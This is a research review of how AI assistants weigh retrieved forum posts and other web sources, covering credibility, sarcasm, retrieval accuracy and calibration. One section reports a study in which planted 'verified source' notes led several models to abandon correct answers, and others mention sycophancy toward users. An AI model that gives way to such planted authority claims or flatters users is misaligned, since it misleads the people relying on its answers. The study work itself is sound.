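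A study that did name its sources gives Zhang's remark more support. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model what figure a particular news site had given and asked for its answer again. If the true answer was 30, the site's figure could be 10, 15, 30, 60 or 90. The researchers used 132 real news sites with known reliability ratings and ran nearly 670,000 trials.

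These models changed their answers barely more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones, and their ability to distinguish the two was close to chance. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving their answers towards the true figures, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

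The two studies of named sources are compatible because they tested different distinctions. A model can learn from ordinary language that a civil registry is more reliable than an anonymous user, but it needs specific knowledge to rank two news sites. Schuster and colleagues also put two documents side by side, while Ashkinaze and colleagues set one site against the model's own earlier answer, so the model had no other outside source to compare the site with.

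An assistant is therefore most likely to favour an official page over a Reddit comment when it has retrieved both, the two clearly disagree, and the text shows who wrote each. If the comment is the only source for a claim, as is common with forum content, the assistant will often accept the claim.

An assistant can also trust a source less when the source's name appears in a different form. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of items with the same content but different source labels. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label was the organisation's name, but in only 53% when it was the X handle, @apfactcheck. An assistant may therefore give a reliable organisation little credit for its reputation when it posts on social media. It could also give too much credit to an impostor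 with a convincing name.

The models in that study adjusted to the subject. They favoured the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. They were much less consistent about follower counts. Some favoured accounts with more followers, and others favoured accounts with fewer. Khan and colleagues also told models to disregard the source, but this rarely removed the preference.

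### Newer models and confident sources

Some 2026 models often abandon a correct answer when a source that sounds authoritative contradicts it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. They asked each model again about trivia questions it had answered correctly, adding a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, made no more mistakes than before.

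In the five open-weight models, the same wrong answer changed the fewest responses when it was worded as a hedged suggestion and the most when it was attributed to a "verified source". In most models, it had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert than when it was attributed to the "verified source".

Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the open-weight models to see whether trust in sources and trust in users work the same way. The researchers measured how the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, h, changed on average when a source endorsed a wrong answer. This gave them a direction, v, scaled to length 1, which they could remove:

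h′ = h − (h · v) v

In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points, but agreement with a wrong user by only 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and agreement with a wrong user by 41.6. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to stop it from agreeing with a wrong source.

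Anyone on a forum can write as if they were "the verified source", even though nobody there is. Kumar and Chopra put their notes directly into the model's input and didn't test whether a search would have found them. As in the study of news sites, the model saw no competing document. The results are a warning about confident claims presented without other sources, but they don't show what GPT-5.4 would do if an official page contradicted the note.

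Asking a model to consider the trustworthiness of its sources first may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a small trial in which a model rated the retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a change too small to mean much.

Assistants also differ in which sources they retrieve, and a model can weigh an official page only if its search returns it. In *WildSEEK* (2026), GPT-5.4 retrieved the largest share of highly credible sources and Gemini-3.1 the smallest. *CIVI* (2026), a test of questions about public services and civic information, measured how many cited pages came from government sites. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most accurate answers but was in the lower group for citing government sites, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini was in the top group despite ranking seventh for accuracy. Gemini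 3.1 Pro was also the model that resisted the false notes, so using official sources and resisting bad ones seem to be separate skills.

Google's AI Overviews appear to choose slightly more credible sites than ordinary search does. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the sites the overviews cited with the links on the first page of results. The cited sites scored higher on three measures of credibility, but one of those was partly based on the other two. On a fourth measure, the cited sites did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. All four measures rate whole websites, so they can't distinguish a careful Reddit thread from a careless one.

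### Jokes and sarcasm

An assistant that judges sources well can still give a wrong answer if it misreads what a post meant. Sarcasm is hard for language models because, as *Sarc7* (2025) explains, its meaning depends on the speaker's intention, tone and shared context as well as the words. A snippet of a post may preserve the words without the tone or context that shows they are sarcastic.

*Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024) tested how sarcasm in retrieved passages affects older Llama 2 and Mistral models. The researchers took factual questions and rewrote the passages a search had retrieved for them, making some sarcastic but correct and others sarcastic and false. A follow-up, *Reading with Intent* (2025), describes two versions of the test, one that placed false passages ahead of correct ones and another that mixed them into the searchable collection.

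Accuracy fell in both versions with false passages. A prompt telling the model that it was reading emotional text from the internet improved results by about 1.8%. Rewriting the sarcastic passages in a neutral tone improved accuracy by 4.3% when the facts were correct, but by only 0.5% and 0.2% when they were false. This suggests that the false facts caused most of the drop in accuracy. Neutral wording doesn't correct a false statement, and it gives a reader one less reason to doubt it.

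Today's models are probably much better at recognising sarcasm, but many forum jokes don't sound sarcastic. Outside its thread, the glue comment reads like a real cooking tip, with an amount to add and a reason for adding it.

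## Does retrieving forum content make answers more or less accurate?

Retrieval clearly made the glue answer worse, but one bad answer can't show whether forum content does more harm than good overall. To find that out, researchers need to ask the same model the same questions with and without forum content in its input:

effect on accuracy = accuracy with forum content − accuracy without it

Retrieval can change many individual answers while barely changing overall accuracy. If forum posts correct 60 answers in every 1,000 but make 50 correct answers wrong, accuracy rises by only one percentage point, even though 110 answers have changed. It would rise by six points if the assistant could recognize and ignore the misleading posts.

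"Without forum content" can also mean either that the model gets nothing in place of the posts or that it gets the next pages in the search results. If a search tool blocked all user-generated content, the open agents that Zhang and colleagues tested would lose about a fifth of their pages, but they would presumably use others instead. A thread about a tax rule, for example, may be better than no evidence but worse than the tax office's own page.

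Very few studies make either comparison. Most research on forums and assistants counts citations or tests planted text, and most tests of retrieval mix forum posts with other sources.

### Reddit as an exam aid

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, came closest because they made both comparisons. They collected 380 billion words from twelve sources, including Reddit and Stack Exchange. Before a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each exam question, their system gave it the three passages that seemed closest in meaning to the question. Two of the five exams cover many academic and professional subjects. The other three cover admissions tests such as the SAT, graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

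| What the model could search | Average over five exams | Competition mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 48.3% | 46.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 48.9% | 46.9% |
| Reddit | 49.0% | 45.9% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 49.0% | 46.1% |
| Wikipedia, 2023 copy | 49.4% | 48.4% |
| Educational text | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Mathematics pages | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| All twelve sources | 52.2% | 50.3% |

Retrieving Reddit content raised the average exam score by 0.7 points, about as much as retrieving from an old copy of Wikipedia, and Stack Exchange content raised it by 0.6. Gains this small could easily be due to chance. So could the one-point drop in mathematics with Reddit content, which amounts to seven questions out of 700. The drop was the same with educational text.

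The researchers also removed one source at a time from the full collection. Removing either Reddit or Stack Exchange lowered the average from 52.2% to 52.1%, while removing the mathematics pages lowered it by 1.2 points. Forum posts therefore added almost nothing to the average once the model could search better material, but they didn't visibly lower it either.

These results are weak evidence about the questions that people take to forums, because exam questions have settled answers that textbooks explain. The system searched a stored copy of the collection and ranked passages by similarity, without using votes or dates. The researchers also deleted paragraphs that closely matched a test question, so that the model couldn't simply look up the answer. That is fair in an exam, but a person with a broken printer hopes to find a thread that repeats their question almost word for word.

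The model is dated too, and retrieval may help stronger models less. In a better version of the system, which supplied ten passages from all twelve sources, Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.8 points on average, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B gained 2.4. On the graduate science questions, the larger model scored lower with retrieval in physics, biology and chemistry, and its chemistry score fell from 50.8% to 45.4%.

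Lyu and colleagues also replaced their collection with a live Google search, which raised the small model's average from 48.3% to 51.3%. They didn't report how much of that gain came from forum pages.

Much of the potential benefit depends on choosing the right passages. On three of the exams, the model averaged 55.0% without retrieval and at most 63.0% with it. When the researchers used the correct answer to pick the three most helpful passages out of 100, the average rose to 71.2%. A real assistant can't choose passages this way, but the 100 passages often included useful text that the system failed to select.

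### Stack Overflow and code

Programming is easier to study than most subjects because researchers can run the code and Stack Overflow holds millions of answers. *CodeRAG-Bench*, a 2024 test, gave GPT-4o several kinds of retrieved text, including Stack Overflow posts. *Never Come Up Empty* (Lei, Noei and colleagues, 2025) gave four small models accepted answers from a store of 3.4 million posts. *SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to find and fix security flaws, with and without Stack Overflow discussions of similar code.

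| Study | Model | Task | Without posts | With posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024) | GPT-4o | Basic programming problems | 75.6% | 91.5% |
| *CodeRAG-Bench* | GPT-4o | Problems that use code libraries | 44.6% | 40.3% |
| *CodeRAG-Bench* | GPT-4o | Completing code in an existing project | 32.4% | 29.0% |
| Lei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Java and Python questions | 5.31 out of 10 | 5.95 out of 10 |
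| Lei and colleagues | Granite 3.1 8B | Same | 6.14 | 6.31 |
| Lei and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Same | 5.83 | 5.96 |
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Same | 6.15 | 5.97 |
| Mukherjee and Hellendoorn | GPT-4o-mini | Fixing insecure code, three collections | 49.1%, 56.5%, 37.5% | 71.7%, 91.3%, 96.7% |

The 16-point gain on basic problems may overstate how much forum posts help, because many of the retrieved posts discussed the exact test problems and could have given away the answers. Official documentation did nearly as well on these problems, at 90.9%. On problems that use code libraries, documentation raised GPT-4o's score to 47.6%, while Stack Overflow posts lowered it. The system gave the model only the first 500 tokens (a few hundred words) of each document, which may have cut off some answers.

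The gains that Lei and colleagues found may not be gains in accuracy. GPT-4o gave each answer a single score for helpfulness, correctness and detail, so a longer answer could win without being more correct. In one case, a two-sentence accepted answer with the right command scored 5, while the model's longer answer, which recommended the same command and listed some alternatives, scored 7. The researchers also created the test questions by rewording questions from the store, so the model could often retrieve an answer to nearly the same question.

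Qwen3-8B scored highest without retrieval and was the only model that didn't improve with it, although its small decline wasn't statistically significant. Lei and colleagues suggest that better-trained models have already learned much of what the posts contain.

The security results are the strongest evidence in favour of forum content. With the same model and basic instructions, adding the discussions raised the repair rate by 23 to 59 percentage points. The discussions helped more than telling the model which type of flaw to look for. However, the repair rate alone doesn't show whether the repaired programs still worked as intended.

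Experts found that 45% of a large sample of Stack Overflow's security answers were insecure, but retrieval still helped in Mukherjee and Hellendoorn's system because the model used comments warning about security problems rather than copying the answers. They built their store from answers with at least one such comment, then searched it for code like the model's. For example, GPT-4 wrote a program that passed a visitor's text straight to the computer's command line, where an attacker could use it to run any command. The system found an answer with the same mistake and a comment warning against it, and the model rewrote the program.

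### When the thread answers another question

A correct post can still lead to a wrong answer if it is about a different problem. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) tested retrieval with Llama 2, a now-obsolete model, on questions from Ask Ubuntu, Server Fault and a Unix forum. With ordinary retrieval, the similarity between the model's answers and the accepted ones barely changed, rising by 0.002 and 0.003 on two sites and falling by 0.009 on the other. All the scores were near 0.8. Similarity is a poor measure of accuracy, but a large gain in accuracy would probably have raised it.

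Banerjee's examples of errors are more informative than the scores:

- A user asked how to change Ubuntu's desktop environment, the whole system of windows and menus. The search found instructions for changing the wallpaper, and the model repeated them.
- A user asked what the command `chmod` does, and the answer described `chown`, a different command.
- A user asked how to allow remote logins through a firewall and also set up a file server. The retrieved text covered only the firewall, and so did the answer.
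- A user asked how to upgrade to the latest version of Ubuntu. The answer explained how to move from version 16.04 to 18.04, which was no longer the latest.
- A user asked how to fix an error and the search found a post from someone who had seen it too. The model replied that some users had faced this error.

An answer could be wrong even if everyone in these threads was right. The test questions dated from 2021 to 2023 and the stored ones from 2019 and 2020, so some of the advice was probably out of date. Banerjee doesn't report how common each error was. Today's models would probably distinguish wallpaper from a desktop environment, but an outdated version number is harder to detect if the thread doesn't include a date.

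Lei and colleagues saw similar failures in a sample of 20 questions, where retrieval improved 75% of the answers and made 25% worse. In two of the failures, the retrieved posts led the model off topic, and in another the model solved a more complicated problem than the one the user asked about.

### Good and bad health pages

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested how models answer health questions when the retrieved text is on topic but wrong. Six models were asked whether particular treatments work, in 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The questions came from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. The models answered each question with no document, then with one document that human assessors had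 judged helpful (credible and in agreement with the medical consensus) or harmful (contradicting the consensus).

These were news and web pages, not forum posts, but the results help to estimate how many bad posts an assistant can tolerate. Suppose that a share h of the retrieved pages is harmful and the rest are helpful. If H is the model's accuracy with a helpful page, W its accuracy with a harmful one and B its accuracy with none, retrieval raises accuracy as long as

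(1 − h) × H + h × W > B

which is the same as

h < (H − B) / (H − W)

For GPT-5 on general health, the formula gives (98.7 − 81.6) / (98.7 − 43.4), or about 31%. If more than 31% of the pages are harmful, GPT-5 would do better with no page. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other results.

| Questions | Model | No page | Helpful page | Harmful page | Break-even share of harmful pages |
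| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General health | GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 15% |
| General health | GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 31% |
| General health | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 44% |
| COVID-19 | GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% | 36% |
| COVID-19 | GPT-5 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 58% |
| COVID-19 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.3% | 92.8% | 66.2% | 24% |

On general health questions, one harmful page roughly halved each model's accuracy. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate without retrieval, so it had the least to gain from a good page, and fewer bad pages would make retrieval harmful overall for it than for the other models. As models learn more in training, retrieved posts will have to be more accurate to improve answers, unless the models also get better at rejecting bad posts.

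The break-even shares are rough. The no-page scores come from one answer to each of 27 or 22 questions. For GPT-5 on general health, the score's 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 96%, so the break-even share could be from 4% to 58%. The formula also assumes that the model sees one page and that every page takes a clear side, but forum comments often don't. The share of bad advice that experts found on health forums ranged from 6% to more than half, depending on the forum and the standard they used.

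Most assistants also retrieve more than one page. Amirshahi and colleagues report that models can stay accurate when given both helpful and harmful evidence, although they tested mixed evidence only on GPT-4.1. That makes forum posts less dangerous when the assistant also retrieves good pages.

With a good page, the assistant can also correct a user's mistaken belief. Without a page, GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions fell from 81.6% to 66.7% when users said they already believed the wrong answer. With a helpful page, its accuracy was 98.7% whether or not users stated the wrong belief.

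The models may be treating each page as evidence, as they should, but without a good way to judge how strong it is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes tests in which models adopted a source's answer more often when they learned that the source had been accurate in the past. That is sensible if the accuracy figure is genuine. Forum comments seldom come with such a figure, so the model has to guess their reliability from the wording.

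### What Google's citations show

The controlled experiments used simplified systems. The best-known figures for a product that people use come from Oumi, an AI startup that tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*. Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the *Times* article, 85% of the answers were accurate in October, when the overviews ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

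Facebook was the second most cited site and Reddit the fourth. Accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7% of the time. That could suggest that Facebook makes answers worse, but the difference is small. With an overall error rate of 9%, the chance that an overview is wrong if it cites Facebook is

(0.09 × 0.07) / (0.09 × 0.07 + 0.91 × 0.05) ≈ 12%

The same calculation gives an error risk of about 9% for an overview that doesn't cite Facebook. An overview that does cite Facebook is therefore about three percentage points more likely to be wrong, though roughly 88 in 100 are still correct. With October's error rate of 15%, the risk would be about 20% for overviews that cite Facebook and about 15% for those that don't.

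The gap is also based on a small number of answers. Even if all 4,326 searches counted, about 390 answers would be wrong in February, and 7% of those, or about 27, would cite Facebook. If wrong answers had cited Facebook as rarely as correct ones did, the number would have been about 19, or roughly eight fewer.

Even a larger gap wouldn't show that Facebook caused the errors. Fewer good pages cover obscure questions, so a search on one is more likely to return Facebook pages, and the model is more likely to be wrong whatever it reads. A fair test would be to rerun the same searches without the Facebook pages.

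In the newspaper's own example, the overview was asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum and answered 1987, although the museum opened in 1986. One of its three sources was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photographs from a visit. The page didn't mention the opening date, so it can't have supplied the wrong year. The error more likely came from Wikipedia, whose article gave both years. Many Facebook pages also belong to public figures, businesses and institutions, and are very different from discussion threads. The newspaper's article gives no comparable figures for Reddit.

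Some of the errors did not come from poor sources. One overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes another case, in which Google found the right tourism page about Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river.

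Of the correct answers, 37% in October and 56% in February were also at least partly ungrounded. Oumi found that only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported, and that the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims. Full support is a strict standard, because an overview fails if it includes even one unsupported extra detail. Oumi also checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, and acknowledges that the model may have used other text.

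Google said the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's own corrected version. That addresses the complaint about wrong answers but not the one about real searches. OpenAI chose the questions partly because at least one AI model had failed them, as The Decoder points out, so the error rate on everyday searches may be lower. But SimpleQA also leaves out questions about advice and opinions, for which assistants use forums most.

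Another of Google's figures suggests that web search as a whole helps a great deal. Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in the company's own tests, and Google says AI Overviews are more accurate than the model alone. Search would have removed about two thirds of the errors if the two tests were comparable, but they probably weren't, since the questions and the version of the model may have differed. The estimate also combines forums with every other kind of page.

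### Grok and breaking news

Retrieving forum posts about an ongoing event should bring both larger risks and larger benefits. The model learned nothing about the event in training, so even an unchecked post may be more accurate than a guess.

People already use Grok this way on a large scale. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts on X that users had asked Grok about. Community Notes contributors had written a note on 15.6% of them, but X displayed one on only 3.3%. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts and found that 4.9% had received at least one note.

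Grok also usually answers before a note appears. Of the 968 posts that eventually displayed a note, only 55 had one before someone asked Grok about them. An assistant that answers early therefore can't rely on the notes to catch its mistakes.

These figures measure how much people use Grok, not how often it is right. Community Notes can't easily serve as an answer key either, because most of the posts have no note. A proper test would save the X posts and web pages available at the time of each question, run the model with and without the X posts, and grade the answers once the facts were clear. It would also have to assess answers from the first hour separately from those from the next day, because the balance between rumours and reliable reports changes quickly.

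### Which questions gain the most

Retrieval helps most when the model's training covered little of the topic. In *CodeRAG-Bench*, even the best-matching documentation didn't help GPT-4o with common code libraries, but it raised the model's score on rarely used ones from 20.7% to 27.6%. Forum posts probably follow the same pattern, although the benchmark didn't test them separately on rare libraries.

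The posts also have to cover the same subject as the question. In the exam experiment, retrieving Stack Exchange posts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the science, technology and mathematics questions in one exam from 60.2% to 63.0%, but did not change its score on the humanities questions.

Retrieval may help less, or even reduce accuracy, when a question asks for an exact figure. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested how well models recalled past events with and without web sources. Sources generally improved recall of widely covered events, such as large movements in stock indexes, but tended to worsen recall of details such as approval ratings, probably because the pages contained several similar numbers and dates. The test didn't isolate forum content, but a long thread in which people quote prices from different years could cause the same confusion.

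Lei and colleagues found that forum posts helped most with how-to programming questions and less with conceptual ones. A programmer can copy or adapt a working example, but a post retrieved for a conceptual question may explain a slightly different idea.

Harmful health pages seem to mislead models more about everyday remedies than about famous controversies. A harmful page cut GPT-5's accuracy from 86.3% to 80.2% on COVID-19 questions, but from 81.6% to 43.4% on other health questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more carefully on COVID-19 because misinformation about it was widespread. The other questions included whether duct tape cures warts and whether toothpaste helps with pimples, which are much closer to what people discuss on an ordinary forum.

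Nobody seems to have run a good test comparing answers with and without retrieval on the questions where forums have the clearest advantage, such as whether an update has broken a printer or a café has closed. The break-even formula suggests that forum content should help there even if many posts are wrong. Suppose an assistant is right about whether a café is still open 50% of the time without retrieval, 95% of the time if it finds a correct post, and 10% of the time if it finds a wrong one. Retrieval then helps as long as fewer than 53% of the posts are wrong. For a tax question, if those figures are 95%, 98% and 50%, retrieval helps only if fewer than about 6% of the posts are wrong.

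Product recommendations are harder to test because a good choice depends on the buyer. Researchers could check facts such as a vacuum cleaner's weight or battery life, but to judge the recommendation itself, they might have to ask buyers a year later whether they were still happy with their purchase. They could then compare buyers who had followed an answer based on a Reddit thread with those whose assistant had no access to the thread.

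## Does the answer show how sure it should be?

Forum posts can improve an assistant's accuracy and still leave it wrong much of the time. In the café example, suppose 40% of the posts are wrong. Reading them raises the assistant's accuracy from 50% to 61%. But if every answer is a flat "it's open" or "it has closed", 39% of the answers are wrong, and the user gets no hint to phone first.

### Measuring calibration

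To measure calibration, researchers usually ask a model to give a percentage with each answer. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

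Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 16 points, usually written as 0.16. The assistant is overconfident at 90% and 70% but underconfident at 50%, and the formula counts both as errors.

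A low error doesn't guarantee that the percentages are useful. In the earlier museum example, an assistant that gave every museum a 60% chance of opening on Mondays would have a calibration error of zero, because six of the ten did open. But its percentages wouldn't help a visitor tell which four were closed. Researchers therefore also report the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. That chance is 50% for the museum assistant, no better than a coin toss, and about 55% for the assistant in the table.

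Ordinary answers rarely contain percentages, so to grade "El Naranjo is highly recommended", a researcher would have to decide what probability the phrase expresses and what would make it wrong. An answer may also contain a dozen claims but only one hedge, such as "may" or "some users report", which could apply to all of them or only to the nearest. Readers can even mistake which side an answer takes, as they often did in an experiment described in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025).

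Asking the model afterwards for its confidence as a percentage only partly solves this problem, because the user never sees the number and it may not match how confident the prose sounds. Most calibration research therefore uses short factual questions with one right answer, but people most need forums for other kinds of questions.

### Searching makes models more sure

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on two sets of factual questions. The model answered from memory, then with instructions to search, and then after further training in how to search. To compare confidence fairly, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three settings.

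| Questions | Setting | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | From memory | 15.5% | 87.9% |
| Natural Questions | Told to search | 34.3% | 90.1% |
| Natural Questions | Trained to search | 43.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | From memory | 18.7% | 85.9% |
| HotpotQA | Told to search | 22.4% | 91.1% |
| HotpotQA | Trained to search | 27.4% | 96.7% |

Searching made the model right more often, but also more confident when it was wrong. A tool that runs code made the model less confident in its wrong answers. On one set of competition mathematics problems, its confidence in those answers fell from 96.8% without the tool to 86.8% after training with it.

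Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model may then be more confident in its answer just because it searched. Forum threads sometimes contain similar feedback to an error message, such as a reply saying that a fix didn't work, but Reddit Answers tends to leave replies out.

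The harm from a confident tone depends on the quality of the sources. When the trained model searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to answer 1,000 factual questions, it was right 34.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.61. With live web search, it was right 76.2% of the time. If its average confidence stayed at about 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from roughly 60 points to 19, even if the model got no better at judging its own answers. Similarly, a confident tone may suit an answer based on a thread about colds, where most of the advice that Farrell checked agreed with the evidence, but not one based on a thread about alternative medicine.

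Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, examined which kinds of retrieved text harm calibration most. They gave four small open-weight models three Wikipedia passages per question and found average calibration errors above 0.4 for every model. They cite a standard that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. They then gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two other passages.

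When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, calibration error rose by 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in the other, while average confidence hardly changed. The models chose an answer and stated it about as confidently as if the sources had agreed. Confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant, or were on the right topic but did not help answer the question.

Forum threads often contain disagreement and replies that don't address the question. If the results carry over to forums, a model could be more confident after reading one useful comment among thirty jokes and thank-yous than after reading that comment alone. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the extra passages for the experiment, and they may be more convincing than ordinary comments.

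Liu and colleagues reduced the error by training models to judge the passages before answering. Under one of their rules, a model should fall back on what it learned in training when passages contradict each other. That makes sense for an encyclopedia question, but if the passages disagree about whether a café closed yesterday, the training data is too old to settle it. The model should then report the disagreement and lower its confidence.

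No published study appears to have measured calibration on forum content. These experiments used Wikipedia and general web search, with models of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, so they can't show how well today's leading assistants match their confidence to the reliability of a Reddit thread. Researchers could find out by asking assistants about threads that experts have already graded and having them state their confidence in each claim as a percentage.

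### How rewriting hides personal experience

The closest evidence on forum content is about wording. Goyal and colleagues took 1,000 of their questions and compared the comments that Reddit Answers quoted with the text it wrote from those comments. They also compared both with the answers GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave to the same questions after a web search.

| Share of words | Quoted comments | Reddit Answers | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
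| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person singular, such as "I" and "my" | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Past tense | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Hedging | 4.0% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Certainty | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

About one in 30 words in the comments was first-person singular, compared with one in 1,750 in Reddit Answers. The two OpenAI models used such words more often than Reddit Answers did, even though they hardly ever drew on Reddit. Because they weren't rewriting the same comments, their answers mainly show that AI prose tends to be impersonal.

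Reddit Answers' responses contained 17% more hedging than their sources and 14% fewer words of certainty. But these word counts don't measure whether the hedges are attached to the claims that need them, or whether there are enough hedges.

It also can't show whether the reader still knows what kind of evidence supports a claim. Suppose a commenter writes, "I stopped taking it with coffee and my headaches went away," and an assistant turns this into "Avoiding coffee may help with headaches." The new sentence is more cautious, but the reader can no longer tell whether it rests on one person's experience, forty comments or a clinical trial. Goyal and colleagues call this "evidentiary flattening".

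The loss matters most for personal experiences, such as a drug's side effects. If a commenter reports that a café was shut yesterday, the assistant can drop the "I" without much harm if it keeps the date. Reddit Answers also quotes some comments directly, and the word counts presumably leave those quotations out. Readers can use the quotations to recover part of what the rewriting removed, which they can't do when an assistant only paraphrases.

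### Claims that the comments don't support

Some claims in an answer may have no basis in the thread. To find these, Goyal and colleagues split answers into single claims, counting advice to call a company separately from the reason for calling it. They searched for support in the quoted comments, then in comments that Reddit Answers had listed but not quoted, and finally in the eight most similar comments from the rest of the retrieved threads. They counted a claim as unsupported only if a checker found no support in any of these places.

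The two automatic checkers flagged 28.8% and 11.0% of the claims, with 8.7% flagged by both. If their verdicts were unrelated, the overlap would be only about 3%, so they are probably detecting some real problems.

They are still too unreliable to give a precise rate. One is only 77.4% accurate on a standard test. The two agreed moderately about the quoted comments, but barely more than chance about those Reddit Answers hadn't used. They may also make the same mistakes, especially on claims such as "many users recommend this", where the support is spread across several comments. The 8.7% is therefore a cautious estimate, but the true rate could still be lower.

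Finance claims had the highest unsupported rate with both checkers, at 37.5% and 13.5%. This ranking may be more reliable than the rates. It matters to users because an unsupported claim about a pension can look just like a well-supported one in the next sentence.

### What a good answer does when sources disagree

An assistant can also misstate its confidence by treating every disagreement alike. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five ways search results can relate to each other. They may agree, give different but compatible answers, express conflicting opinions or research findings, differ because some are out of date, or differ because some are false.

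The researchers, most of them at Google, collected 458 questions with about nine search results each. Trained annotators decided which relation applied, and an AI judge checked whether models answered appropriately. The judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. The last two columns of the table show results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasoned before answering. It received a plain prompt in one test and had to name the kind of conflict first in the other.

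| How the results relate | Questions | What a good answer does | Plain prompt | Named the conflict first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They agree | 161 | Answers directly, without adding doubt | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| They are different but compatible | 115 | Combines them, without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Opinions or findings conflict | 115 | Describes the disagreement neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% |
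| Some are out of date, or some are false | 62 and 5 | Gives the newest answer, or ignores the false one | 74.2% | 75.8% |

The models tested gave appropriate answers to the plain prompt 59% to 68% of the time. But on questions with a single right answer, they included that answer about 90% of the time, so much of the problem was in how they presented the evidence.

Gemini sometimes sounded too sure and sometimes too doubtful. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of its failures and found that when opinions conflicted, it often gave only one side or strongly favoured one. When the sources agreed or some were just old, it often expressed doubt or listed several answers unnecessarily. Telling it to hedge more would fix the first problem but make the second one worse.

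The hard part seems to be recognizing the type of conflict. Even the best model identified it correctly only 65.3% of the time. When the researchers gave Gemini the correct type, it handled conflicting opinions appropriately in 87.9% of cases.

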